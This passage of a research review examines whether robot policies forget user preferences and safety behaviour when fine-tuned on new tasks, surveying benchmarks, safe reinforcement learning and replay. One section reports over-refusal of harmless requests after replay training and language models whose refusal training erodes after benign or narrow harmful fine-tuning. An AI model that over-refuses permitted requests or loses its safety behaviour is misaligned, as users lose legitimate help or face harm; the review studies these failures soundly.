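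The order of the tasks also affects the result. Liu and colleagues tried five orders with two methods and found that performance varied, significantly for PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task. The VLA study used one order throughout, so its models are comparable, but another order might change their ranking. NBT also counts every task equally, even though in a series of ten, nine stages follow the first task and only one follows the ninth. No stage follows the tenth, so if a family teaches its robot about handles last, this test can't detect whether the robot would forget that lesson.

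Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make VLAs look more resistant to forgetting than they are, because the tasks resemble one another and some models may have seen similar ones in pretraining. In their own tests, sequential fine-tuning on five single-arm tasks gave a backward transfer of −81 on a scale of 100. But GR00T also forgot severely in simulation, with an NBT of 0.758 on the ten long tasks without replay. The two results are hard to compare because NBT averages over intermediate stages, while backward transfer uses only the last stage.

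Zhu and colleagues' most useful warning for preferences concerns scaling. A VLA's outputs are numbers in a standard range, and software converts them into physical movements using statistics from the training data. Zhu and colleagues object that earlier studies calculated these statistics from all the tasks in advance, including ones the robot hadn't yet reached. They also found that inconsistent scaling between tasks disrupted learning. A change of scale could plausibly look like forgetting, too. If the dishwasher demonstrations contain larger movements and the software adopts their range, the same network output will move the arm faster near the toddler. The robot would seem to have forgotten to slow down even if its weights still encoded the preference.

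### A direct test of preference retention

To measure how well a robot retains a preference, researchers could start with two copies of a robot that already shelves mugs reliably. They would teach one copy to turn the handles outward and give the other the same amount of mug-shelving practice without that preference. Both copies would then train identically on other tasks, such as loading the dishwasher. The second copy would show how often handles end up outward anyway, and whether the dishwasher demonstrations encourage one direction.

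After each stage, the researchers would test both copies on the original mug and on unfamiliar ones, and report success and the preference label separately. For user-profile preferences, success should include any object that fits the wording of the task. Let p be the average label of the taught copy on completed attempts and b the same average for the untaught copy. With 0 marking the test right after the preference lessons and t a later test,

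retention_t = (p_t − b_t) / (p_0 − b_0).

A value of 1 means the lessons still make as much difference as they did at first, and 0 means they make none. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.45 while b rises from 0.25 to 0.30, retention is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23. If success on the mug task fell only from 0.90 to 0.88 over the same period, the robot kept its skill and lost most of the preference. The score makes sense only if p_0 is well above b_0, since otherwise the robot never learned the preference.

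The later training should have at least two versions, because losing a preference to unrelated data is different from learning its opposite. The new demonstrations would involve no mugs in one version and include mugs with handles facing any direction in the other. The user's wishes would stay fixed throughout, since changing them requires different scoring. The tests should also run both with and without the preference in the prompt, because a robot that follows the preference when reminded has lost less than one that ignores the reminder.

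Researchers would need to repeat the whole sequence with several training seeds and task orders, and place the preference lessons at different points in it. They would also need far more than 20 attempts per test. Each test needs about 150 completed attempts for a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in the share of handles facing outward to be twice its standard error. On a real robot, they should save a copy of the model from just after the preference lessons and test it again alongside the retrained one. If the saved copy has also got worse, the cause is something other than forgetting, such as a moved camera or a change in scaling.

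To test a safety rule such as slowing down near the toddler, the researchers would use a dummy and record the robot's speed and distance from it throughout each attempt. Along with the average label, they should report the share of attempts with any violation and the highest speed near the dummy. A robot that slows down on 49 of 50 passes can have an average label of 0.98, which would hide the one pass at full speed.

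## What have experiments found about preferences in particular?

Li and colleagues' benchmark, *LIBERO-PeRM*, has most of what a direct test of preference retention would need. It pairs tasks that carry a preference with matching tasks that don't, and it scores success and satisfaction separately. The researchers also used it to train a policy in two stages, but they taught ordinary tasks before preferences. The household robot learned in the opposite order, with mug handles before the dishwasher.

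The benchmark has 312 simulated tasks. Of these, 100 test a single preference at a time, 100 test what happens with more data or a new room layout, 64 combine two preferences, and 48 set up conflicts. Of the 37 preferences, 8 concern motion, 14 concern skills, and 15 come from a user's profile. Examples are "slow down" and "throw instead of placing".

To produce demonstrations, the researchers recorded one human example of each skill, and a motion-planning program generated many variations. For user-profile preferences, a vision-language model also made small changes to the scene, such as adding a red object for a user who prefers red ones. For motion and skill preferences, it only chose the object or area that the preference applied to. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences would be in a real home. The average was 8.35 out of 10, with motion preferences highest at 9.25 and user-profile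 preferences lowest at 7.73.

### Policies that had never learned the preferences

Li and colleagues first gave six VLAs the preferences in the prompt, without any preference training. All figures are percentages:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks: success | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | User profile: both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
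| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 was the strongest overall, and it still mostly ignored what the user wanted. The altered scenes don't explain this, because it completed 97.6% of the ordinary tasks in those same scenes. For both motion and skill preferences, its satisfaction score is exactly a quarter of its success rate. The simplest explanation is that nearly every completed attempt received the label 1/4.

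Li and colleagues also report an overall satisfaction score of 37.9% for π0.5, which is higher than its score in any of the three groups. An average over the same attempts can't exceed the highest group score, so the group scores are safer to rely on.

### Ordinary tasks first, preferences second

The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 using LoRA, a common kind of adapter. They made three versions. One learned only the preference tasks. Another learned the ordinary LIBERO tasks and then the preference tasks, and the last learned a mixture of the two. These are their final scores, again in percentages:

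| | Preferences only | Ordinary tasks, then preferences | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary tasks | not reported | 52.3 | 91.0 |
| Success on preference tasks | 85.0 | 74.8 | 84.6 |
| Satisfaction, all preferences | 82.5 | 74.7 | 84.5 |
| Satisfaction, motion | 85.4 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Satisfaction, skill | 76.7 | 72.1 | 89.3 |
| Satisfaction, user profile | 85.2 | 81.0 | 91.3 |
| Satisfaction when the prompt gives the preference as context | 42.6 | 68.3 | 70.1 |

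The version that learned preferences second completed only 52.3% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 91.0% for the mixture. This looks like severe forgetting of skills, even though the two kinds of task had a lot in common, since Li and colleagues built the preference tasks from LIBERO scenes. But they don't report how well this version did between the two stages, so we can compare it only with the mixture, not with its own earlier performance. The 97.6% in the first table isn't a measure of that earlier performance, because it comes from an off-the-shelf policy tested before any of this training.

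The result shows that preference training displaced ordinary behaviour, but not whether training on ordinary tasks would displace preferences. The approximation for a small training step suggests that each kind of training should interfere with the other, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. But the approximation doesn't predict how large the damage would be after thousands of steps, and a preference learned from a few corrections may behave quite differently from a skill learned from many demonstrations.

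On the preference tasks, the sequential version's satisfaction (74.7%) almost equals its success (74.8%), so when it completed a task, it nearly always did so in the way the user wanted. It did worse than the mixture because it completed fewer tasks. This is clearest for motion and skill preferences, because ignoring a user's profile can itself count as failing the task.

On motion preferences, such as slowing down or keeping away from an object, the mixed version completed only 66.9% of tasks, compared with 90.0% for the version that learned only preferences. Its satisfaction rate was 66.1%, almost the same as its completion rate, so here too most of the loss was in completing tasks. Li and colleagues describe this as a drawback of mixed training, but the sequential version did about as badly on motion satisfaction, at 67.4%, even though it had trained on preferences last. Learning ordinary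 tasks seems to have made motion preferences harder to learn, whether it came before or alongside them. The people who rated the benchmark found motion preferences the most plausible group.

The last row of the table suggests that some of what was learned in the first stage survived. In these tests, the preference is part of a description of the situation and is sometimes only implied. For example, the prompt describes a mug as hot from the microwave, and the robot should infer that it must use the handle. The version trained only on preference tasks scored 42.6%. The sequential version scored 68.3%, close to the mixture, so its earlier training on ordinary tasks apparently still helped it interpret unfamiliar wording, even though it had lost much of its success on those tasks. However, the researchers increased the number of training steps with the amount of data, so the extra practice may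 account for part of the improvement.

Li and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance could explain some of these differences. It probably doesn't explain the 39-point gap on ordinary tasks, but it might explain the 10-point gap on preference tasks.

The researchers could reverse the order with little new material by training π0.5 on the preference tasks, testing it, training it on ordinary LIBERO tasks and testing it again. Pathak and Krishna's simulation of an absent user comes close to such a test, but the remaining users were teaching the robot the opposite habit rather than an unrelated task.

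### Failures that resemble forgetting

*LIBERO-PeRM* also shows that a robot can appear to forget a preference without any further training. In one test, Li and colleagues changed the layout of the scene but kept the task and the preference the same. For the version trained only on preferences, success fell from 85.0% to 37.5% and satisfaction fell from 82.5% to 28.4%. Even among completed attempts, the average preference label dropped from about 0.97 to 0.76. A family that rearranged its kitchen in the same week as the dishwasher lessons could easily mistake the effect of the new layout for forgetting caused by the lessons.

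Policies did better in unfamiliar layouts with more training data, but they still did poorly when the task was also new. In the layouts they had trained on, policies learned better when the same number of demonstrations, about 2,250, came from five layouts instead of two. Adding matching demonstrations without a preference also helped there, even with no new layouts. Li and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations help the policy separate the preference from the scene. If every demonstration in one kitchen has the handle facing outward, the policy may link the handle's direction to the kitchen instead of the prompt's wording.

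Preferences learned together can also be hard to separate. The researchers trained a policy on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then asked for only the second. The policy completed 37.5% of the tasks and scored zero for satisfaction. If the grandmother always asks for "handle outward" and "slow down" together, and later asks only for "handle outward", the robot might ignore her. That would look like complete forgetting, although the robot had never learned "handle outward" as a separate request.

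The policy did somewhat better in the reverse case, following two separately learned preferences at once in 25% of attempts. A test that combines two old preferences therefore can't show whether the policy has lost either one, so each also needs its own test.

The conflict tests put incompatible requests into a single prompt. When two preferences clashed, the policy did not clearly favor either one. It completed 66% of the tasks and scored 47.8% for satisfaction, even though the score was based on whichever preference it had followed better. When a preference clashed with the task itself, the policy followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. These figures match 8, 7 and 9 out of 24 attempts. If the sample was that small, the difference between the first two means very little.

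Neither conflict test shows what happens when one family member's lesson comes weeks after another's, or whether a robot notices a conflict or asks the user what to do. The whole benchmark also runs in simulation, with a fixed list of unchanging preferences that people can state in words, so it can't show how preferences hold up over months in a home.

### When the words lose their meaning

A preference stored in a prompt or an external memory can stay intact while the policy loses the ability to interpret it. For example, a robot asked to keep clothes with a particular care symbol out of the dryer has to recognise the symbol. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) studied whether such visual knowledge survives when researchers turn a vision-language model into a robot policy.

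Researchers compared OpenVLA-7B with Prismatic, the vision-language model it came from. In each simulated test, OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board whose picture matched the instruction, such as a blue shape, a weather icon or a traffic sign. The carrot was always easy to grasp, so that failures would mostly reflect a misunderstanding of the picture. Prismatic couldn't move anything, so the researchers showed it the same scenes and asked whether the correct board was there and where it was.

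OpenVLA and its parent model, Prismatic, both scored 69% on colour. Prismatic scored 62% on both public information signs and weather icons, while OpenVLA scored 24% and 32%. The gaps were also clear for arrows, shapes and traffic signs. The gap was smaller on laundry symbols, at 37% to 30%, and only two points on odd and even numbers, which is within the reported error. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA retained its knowledge of colour because colour is useful for controlling a robot and common in robot data, while the other concepts were missing from that data.

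This fits the argument that training does little to protect features that the new tasks don't use. Four of *LIBERO-PeRM*'s user-profile preferences, such as "prefer red objects", depend on colour. Others depend on knowing which foods are dairy products or which drinks are sweet. If Kachaev and colleagues' explanation is right, further training on robot tasks might leave the colour preferences usable but weaken the others. But they didn't test food categories or any preference about how to do a task.

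Another weakness of the comparison is that answering a question and moving a carrot are different tests. A model could recognise a weather icon and still fail to act on it. The researchers also examined the models' internal representations of the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" in questions about photographs. These formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. This supports the idea that robot training changed the representations themselves, although a two-dimensional plot shows such clusters only roughly.

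Kachaev and colleagues also tested OpenVLA before and after fine-tuning it on 1,400 demonstrations. They used a linear probe trained to identify the contents of ordinary photographs from the model's visual features. The probe's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.5%, so one round of task training did only modest damage to the information a probe could extract from the features. The much larger gaps in the carrot test are between OpenVLA and its parent model, so they include the effects of OpenVLA's large-scale robot pretraining.

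The researchers also tried to prevent the damage. Freezing the visual encoder during fine-tuning made things worse, with the policy succeeding in at most 5% of attempts in every test scenario. Another method added a term to the training loss that kept features in the middle of the network close to those of a separate, frozen vision model. This raised OpenVLA's score from 69% to 82% on colour and from 40% to 48% on shape. It changed little on most of the other concepts, so it helped least where the losses were greatest.

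### How people respond when a robot forgets

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 people each visited a laboratory five times to teach a real robot the names of household objects, five per visit. They could then put objects on a table and ask the robot to point to one by name. The names were personal, as preferences are, although the experiment concerned neither preferences nor skills. One participant called a glue stick "Tom", which no general dataset would have taught the robot.

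Each participant was assigned one of three learning methods. With sequential fine-tuning, the robot trained only on the latest objects. A second method kept a separate summary of each object's visual features, and a third retrained the robot on all the stored images after every visit. The fine-tuned robot found the right object 52% of the time in the first session, 29% in the second and 26% in the fifth. Robots using the other two methods found it 55% and 51% of the time in the fifth session, so even without much forgetting they were wrong about half the time.

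Participants noticed the difference. Their average trust in the fine-tuned robot fell from 2.52 to 1.51 on a five-point scale. Its usability rating fell from 73 to 59 out of 100, while usability didn't change significantly for the other two robots. All three robots had similar competence ratings at the start, but by the last session the fine-tuned robot scored 3.27 out of 7, compared with 4.49 and 4.63 for the others. Forgetting didn't make the robot seem less warm or cause more discomfort, and participants didn't find the teaching more demanding.

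Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues report in *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* that the same participants, when interviewed, distinguished forgetting from ordinary mistakes. They commented that the robot was unreliable about equally often for all three methods. They commented that it was forgetful 22 times for the fine-tuned robot, five times for the one that retrained on everything, and once for the one that kept summaries. One person couldn't tell whether the robot or their own teaching was at fault.

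People who noticed the robot's forgetting rarely corrected it. Ayub and colleagues found that 33 of 60 participants retaught an object from the current session after the robot got it wrong, but only 11 ever retaught one from an earlier session. By the last session, participants with programming experience showed the fine-tuned robot more than 11 images per object, compared with about three for the others. If families behave the same way, a robot that relies on its users to repeat old lessons will forget many of those lessons, particularly in homes where nobody knows how it learns.

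Participants in Ayub and colleagues' study could choose which objects to test, and in later sessions many of those with the fine-tuned robot tested mostly new ones. This made the robot's accuracy look better than a full test would have. It also suggests that a family busy checking the latest lesson could take a long time to notice a forgotten preference. A mug left with its handle against the wall is easier to miss than a robot pointing to the wrong object, and the family may not notice until the grandmother reaches for the mug.

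All the participants were students aged 18 to 37, and their sessions were about six days apart. Older people who depend on a robot every day might respond differently, reteaching it more often or giving up on it sooner. Some of the students also forgot what they had taught the robot. One couldn't remember what "Tom" was and asked the robot to find it, and the robot pointed to the glue. A family with no record of what it taught the robot would have similar trouble telling whether the robot had forgotten a preference or had never learned it.

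## Do robots forget safety behaviour when they learn new tasks?

Experiments suggest that robots can lose safety behaviour when they learn new tasks. A family can reteach a robot that forgets which way mug handles should face, but one that forgets to slow down near a toddler may hurt the child before anyone notices. There is less evidence for the loss of safety behaviour than for the loss of skills. Most of it comes from simulations in which researchers programmed the safety limit themselves, so it doesn't show what happens to a rule that a user taught.

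### How researchers state a limit

Safe reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a bound *d*:

maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t · C_t] ≤ d.

Here r_t and C_t are the reward and cost at time step t, γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count slightly less, and E is the average over many attempts.

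The bound is a *soft* limit because it applies to an average. Suppose d is 25 and each time step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. If we ignore γ, a robot that speeds for 500 steps in one attempt out of 20, and obeys the speed limit in the other 19, has an average cost of 25 and satisfies the bound. A family would want a *hard* limit near the toddler, which the robot must never break.

A robot that keeps learning also has obligations to its earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues require the current policy to meet two conditions on every earlier task k:

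- its reward on task k is no more than a small tolerance ε below that of the best policy for the task;
- its expected cost on task k is no higher than that task's bound, d_k.

After the dishwasher lessons, the household robot should therefore still shelve mugs almost as well as before and stay within its speed limit. It could easily remember how to shelve mugs but exceed the limit. Coursey and colleagues' forgetting scores leave out cost, so their evidence on whether robots forget safety behaviour comes from how costs change during training.

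### Three simulated robots

One of the researchers' two simulated walking robots, the half-cheetah, has a front leg, a back leg and a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million time steps, the simulator removes a leg or restores it. The other robot, the ant, has four legs and loses two at a time. The researchers chose such drastic changes because their earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), found that one policy could handle every version of the robot after milder changes, such as to mass or friction.

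The third robot is an arm that learns to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeats the series, spending two million time steps on each task. It must never tip over a coffee mug, which stands at a random spot between the arm and its goal. This rule stays the same throughout, and the robot always receives the mug's position as an input. The researchers chose three similar tasks because their methods couldn't reliably learn most of the tasks in a standard ten-task series, even without safety limits or task changes.

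Each method was trained with five random seeds. The baseline was PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that ignores cost. At every update, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and predicted to keep cost within the limit. Two other safe methods, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust its size according to whether the robot is over the limit.

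### Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC

Coursey and colleagues also tested two ways of combining safety with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Safe EWC* works as follows:

1. At each time step, replace the reward r with r − βC, where C is the cost and β is 5.
2. Train the policy with PPO on this reduced reward.
3. When the task ends, save the weights and estimate how much each one influenced the robot's choice of actions.
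4. On later tasks, apply the EWC penalty to changes in the influential weights.

The policy should learn to avoid violations in the first two steps, and the last two should then protect what it learned.

*Cost-Fisher EWC* leaves the reward alone and changes the importance estimate instead. For weight i, the estimate is

F_i = (1/N) · Σ g²_(n,i) / (1 + c_n),

where N is the number of recorded actions, g_(n,i) measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the probability of action n, and c_n is the cost of that action. An action that broke no rule counts in full. One taken while the mug leans at 9° counts for a tenth, and one taken while it lies flat counts for 1/91. The idea is to protect the weights behind safe actions and let later training overwrite those behind unsafe ones.

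The table shows average results, with costs comparable only within a column.

| Method | Arm: success | Arm: cost | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: cost | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 2,079 | 7,368 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 | 2,037 | 6,423 | 11,062 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 126,259 | 2,067 | 6,294 | 11,209 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 1,536 | 496 | 886 |
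| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 | 1,554 | 831 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | 1,488 | 577 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 1,631 | 393 | 312 |

Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as ordinary EWC on all three robots. It doesn't train the robot to behave safely in the first place, because the reward still favours speed. Its discount is also coarse for the running robots. If the half-cheetah speeds at nearly every step, the formula halves the importance of nearly every weight, which amounts to using a weaker EWC penalty.

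Safe EWC did far better on the half-cheetah, with a cost of 393 against 6,423 for ordinary EWC. But this gap is weak evidence about forgetting, because ordinary EWC never learned the speed limit and so had no safe behaviour to preserve. The comparison leaves out PPO trained on the same reduced reward but without EWC, which would be needed to show how much of Safe EWC's advantage comes from memory.

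Coursey and colleagues tried moving the cost penalty from the reward into the training loss. The reward, forgetting and cost scores matched those of ordinary elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to the last reported digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms, but identical scores suggest that it had no effect at all. A recorded cost is already a fixed number when the weights are updated, so adding it to the loss probably did not change the gradient.

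On the arm, Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost but completed only 14% of its attempts, compared with CPO's 85%. The size of the penalty may explain much of this failure. In the earlier paper, the researchers set β to 5 for the running robots by dividing EWC's highest reward by its highest cost. They kept that value for the arm, where a fallen mug adds a cost of 90 per step. Multiplied by β, this takes 450 points off the arm's reward at each step, compared with 5 for a speeding half-cheetah. The arm could therefore do well by staying away from the mug, even though the mug stood between it and the goal.

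The safe methods had a similar problem. Coursey and colleagues set the bound to 25 on every robot, explaining that a 25° tilt should be acceptable. But the bound in their equations applies to the total over an attempt, so a mug that lies flat for a single time step exceeds it. Over 500 steps, a bound of 25 allows an average tilt of 0.05°. If the software applied the bound this way, that would help explain why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID hardly learned the tasks.

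### Does a burst of violations show forgetting?

The most direct sign of forgetting came when the arm moved from the faucet to the button. CPO's violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug hadn't changed, and did so again when the arm returned to the button later in the series. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets to respect the limit when the reward changes. Safe EWC showed no such rise in violations.

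The first burst is weak evidence of forgetting, because the arm had never pushed the button before. It needed a new path around the mug, and until it found one, it may have knocked the mug over even if it remembered everything it learned at the faucet. Similarly, a home robot that carries cups carefully across the kitchen might spill one the first time it climbs a step, even if it hasn't forgotten how to carry them.

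The second burst is better evidence, since by then the arm had already learned to push the button safely. But CPO also lost some of its skill between visits. When it returned, its success rate was 24 percentage points lower on the button, though this varied greatly between seeds, and 81 points lower on the drawer. An arm that has forgotten how to reach the button may hit the mug out of clumsiness. It would then have forgotten a skill rather than a safety rule, and practice at the task would fix it. Elsewhere in the paper, the plotted costs of all the methods, including Safe EWC, rise at the start of a task, which also suggests that unfamiliar conditions explain part of the effect.

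Safe EWC's smooth record isn't clear evidence that it remembered safe behaviour either. By the end of training it succeeded at the faucet in 3% of attempts, at the button in 39% and at the drawer in none, so it often had little behaviour to disrupt. Its total safety cost on the button task was 42,172, about five times CPO's 8,388, even though CPO pushed the button successfully every time. A short burst of violations can do less total harm than a steady run of smaller ones, which a family watching only for sudden changes would miss.

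The results also vary widely. On the arm, CPO's average cost was 68,818 (standard deviation 92,071) and Safe EWC's was 25,014 (standard deviation 23,110). These standard deviations combine differences between tasks and between seeds, so they don't show how reliably one method beats the other on a given task. On the half-cheetah, the large gap between the methods that count cost and those that ignore it is convincing, but the gap between Safe EWC (393 ± 452) and CPO (496 ± 110) could be due to chance. One result in the earlier paper hints that Safe EWC does remember safe behaviour. On the intact half-cheetah, it began with more violations than CPO and had fewer by the fourth visit, although by then it had also had more practice.

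The simulator also signalled each task change to the learning methods. EWC needs this signal because it saves the weights and estimates their importance at the end of a task. A robot in a family kitchen gets no such signal, and the family may mix lessons about the dishwasher with corrections about mugs on the same afternoon.

### Testing the old task again

Researchers can separate forgetting from unfamiliarity by putting the robot back in the old task after it has learned the new one. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) did this in *SafeAdapt* with programs that move around a grid. In one of their worlds, the program must cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. They trained the program in a changed version of the world, then checked whether it still chose safe moves in the original. Programs trained with EWC could forget safe behaviour they had learned. This is clearer evidence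 of forgetting than the burst on the arm, although it comes from a much simpler setting.

The paper also describes a way to rule out this kind of forgetting. Someone first labels every move that could lead to an unsafe square. The program then calculates a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the policy will choose a safe move wherever an unsafe one exists. If later training pushes a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the edge.

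For example, suppose a robot near the toddler can move slowly or fast, and two weights directly set the scores of these actions at 2 and 1. If each weight can change by at most 0.4, the score for moving slowly can't fall below 1.6 and the score for moving fast can't rise above 1.4, so the robot will choose to move slowly whatever the later training contains. EWC penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, so a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

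The guarantee covers only situations that someone has labelled, and only a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action. Someone can list every square in a grid, but not every image a home robot's camera might produce. The calculated ranges tend to shrink as networks get deeper, so a large VLA might have little room left to learn.

Some evidence comes from physical robots. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) pretrained policies in varied simulations, then let them keep adapting on a real robot. They combined a cost limit with a penalty on changes to important weights. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, reports that this reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested. It also warns that a robot that still performs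 its task well may not still be safe, and that such results may not hold after a further change to the model or the surroundings. Adapting one task to a real robot is also a smaller step than learning a new household chore.

Better training methods may ease the trade-off between caution and success. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that penalties on average cost tend to leave either some violations or an overly cautious robot. They train a second network to predict whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. While it can, training focuses on the task, but close to danger it focuses on returning to safety. Across five benchmarks, this cut the cost of violations by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method. These results show how well a VLA can learn a safety limit, but not whether it retains that limit when it later learns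 new tasks.

### Language models also lose safety training

The best evidence that harmless lessons can weaken safety comes from language models. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a model called LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film reviews or 10,000 programming exercises, none of them harmful, and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests:

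| Fine-tuning method | After maths | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The damage depended heavily on the new task. Unsafe answers were ten times as common after training on maths as after training on the same number of film-review examples. A manufacturer that found one update harmless could therefore be wrong to assume the next would be too.

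Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay mixes in a few hundred stored safety examples and trains the model to reproduce its original outputs on them. It reduced maths accuracy only slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0%. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) did worse on both safety and accuracy after fine-tuning on programming, where it lowered the model's score on the new task from 20.7% to 8.5%.

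Replay also made the model overcautious. In a second set of tests, harmful examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data. After maths training, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. A robot with the same fault might slow down for a doll as if it were a toddler. With Learning without Forgetting, only 2.7% of answers were unsafe in that test, but this rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up a fifth of the maths data.

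Fine-tuning a model on harmful data about one subject can make its answers on other subjects harmful too. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) fine-tuned a model that reads text and images on about 1,500 racially stereotyping examples, then asked it about unrelated subjects. On a scale where 100 is the worst, its answers scored 70.7 when the questions came with pictures and 41.2 when they were text alone. With the smallest adapter tested, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong. The model had learned something harmful rather than simply forgetting its earlier training, but the result suggests that asking a robot in words whether it should slow down near children is a poor test of whether it will.

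The general mechanism should carry over to robots, since many VLAs contain a language model, but it's less clear that a robot has much of the language model's safety training left to lose. Robot training seems to have weakened OpenVLA's knowledge of traffic signs and weather icons, and Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Actions as Language* that such training often weakens a model's reasoning too. They try to avoid this by describing the robot's movements in ordinary language, so that the new data resemble the data the model was first trained on. They focus on general ability rather than safety, but a robot that no longer understands a hazard is unlikely to avoid it.

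Refusing a request also differs from moving safely. A language model can refuse in its first sentence, whereas a robot has to control its speed many times a second, and small errors accumulate over a long movement. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, add that most VLAs learn by copying demonstrations in which safety is only implicit. The household robot may slow down near people because its teachers did, without any training example that marks fast movement as wrong. The survey calls accidental changes to safe behaviour after an update "safety drift", and notes that testing every possible situation after each update is impractical.

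Even the ranking of remedies may not transfer from language models to robots. Replay gave the best protection in Alssum and colleagues' language models, but it did badly in Coursey and colleagues' robot simulations. On the half-cheetah it earned a reward of 505, about a quarter of what PPO earned, and on the other two robots it ran out of memory. The low reward may be because Coursey and colleagues paired replay with a learning method that normally uses only fresh experience.

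### Limits that training can't change

If learning can erase a safety rule, designers can keep the most important rules outside the network, in a fixed controller between the policy and the motors. The controller checks each movement the policy outputs against limits such as a maximum speed within two metres of a person. If the movement would break a limit, the controller slows it, replaces it or stops the robot. The family can then keep teaching the robot to use the dishwasher without changing these limits.

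Factories already work this way. According to the survey by Li, Yin and colleagues, the industrial standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 set requirements for limiting force, monitoring speed and stopping safely, and a VLA in a factory has to work within certified systems of this kind. For speed and force near people, these systems give much stronger protection than anything in the experiments above, because they don't depend on what the network remembers.

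But a fixed controller can enforce only what it can measure. Speed, force and distance are easy to state as numbers. To follow "Don't leave a hot mug where the toddler can reach it", the robot has to detect what is hot and predict how far the toddler can reach and where the child might go next. The survey mentions that robot planning systems don't always reject an instruction to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on, even though every movement in that task could be slow and gentle. It also mentions a service robot that avoids collisions but blocks the path of someone in a wheelchair.

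The controller also needs to detect the people it protects. If it relies on the VLA's own visual encoder to find the toddler, fine-tuning could weaken that detection too. A separate sensor avoids this, but a simple one may not distinguish a child from a chair, so the robot would have to move slowly around furniture as well. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil or someone is leaning on it.

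Anisimov and colleagues object that overriding unsafe actions can hide forgetting rather than prevent it. Suppose the dishwasher lessons erase the household robot's habit of slowing down near people. The controller still enforces the speed limit there, so the family sees nothing wrong. The loss shows only when the controller doesn't limit the robot's speed, perhaps because the toddler is behind a sofa where the sensor can't see. A robot that had kept the habit would have slowed down on hearing the child.

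Recording every correction the controller makes could help reveal this kind of loss. If the controller corrected the robot's speed twice a day before the dishwasher lessons and forty times a day afterwards, in the same rooms and with the same people around, the policy has probably forgotten something. These records wouldn't show whether the robot had forgotten what it learned about the hot mug, because the controller has no rule about that.

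## Does replaying old data keep preferences?

Experience replay, in which a robot keeps practising on stored examples while it learns something new, has the best results so far of any remedy for forgetting. The main experiments all measure whether robots keep their skills. Nobody has run the same tests on users' preferences, so the claims below about mug handles and toddlers are inferences.

### How replay works

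Zhu and colleagues used this procedure on their real robot arms:

1. Train the policy on the first task as usual.
2. Pick a random 20% of that task's demonstrations and put them in a *buffer*, a store of old examples.
3. While training on the next task, take each batch of examples from the buffer with probability 0.2, and from the new task otherwise.
4. Extend the training from 4,000 steps to 5,000, so that the new task still gets about 4,000 of them.
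5. When the task is finished, add some of its demonstrations to the buffer and throw out some older ones, so that every task has an equal share and the total stays the same.

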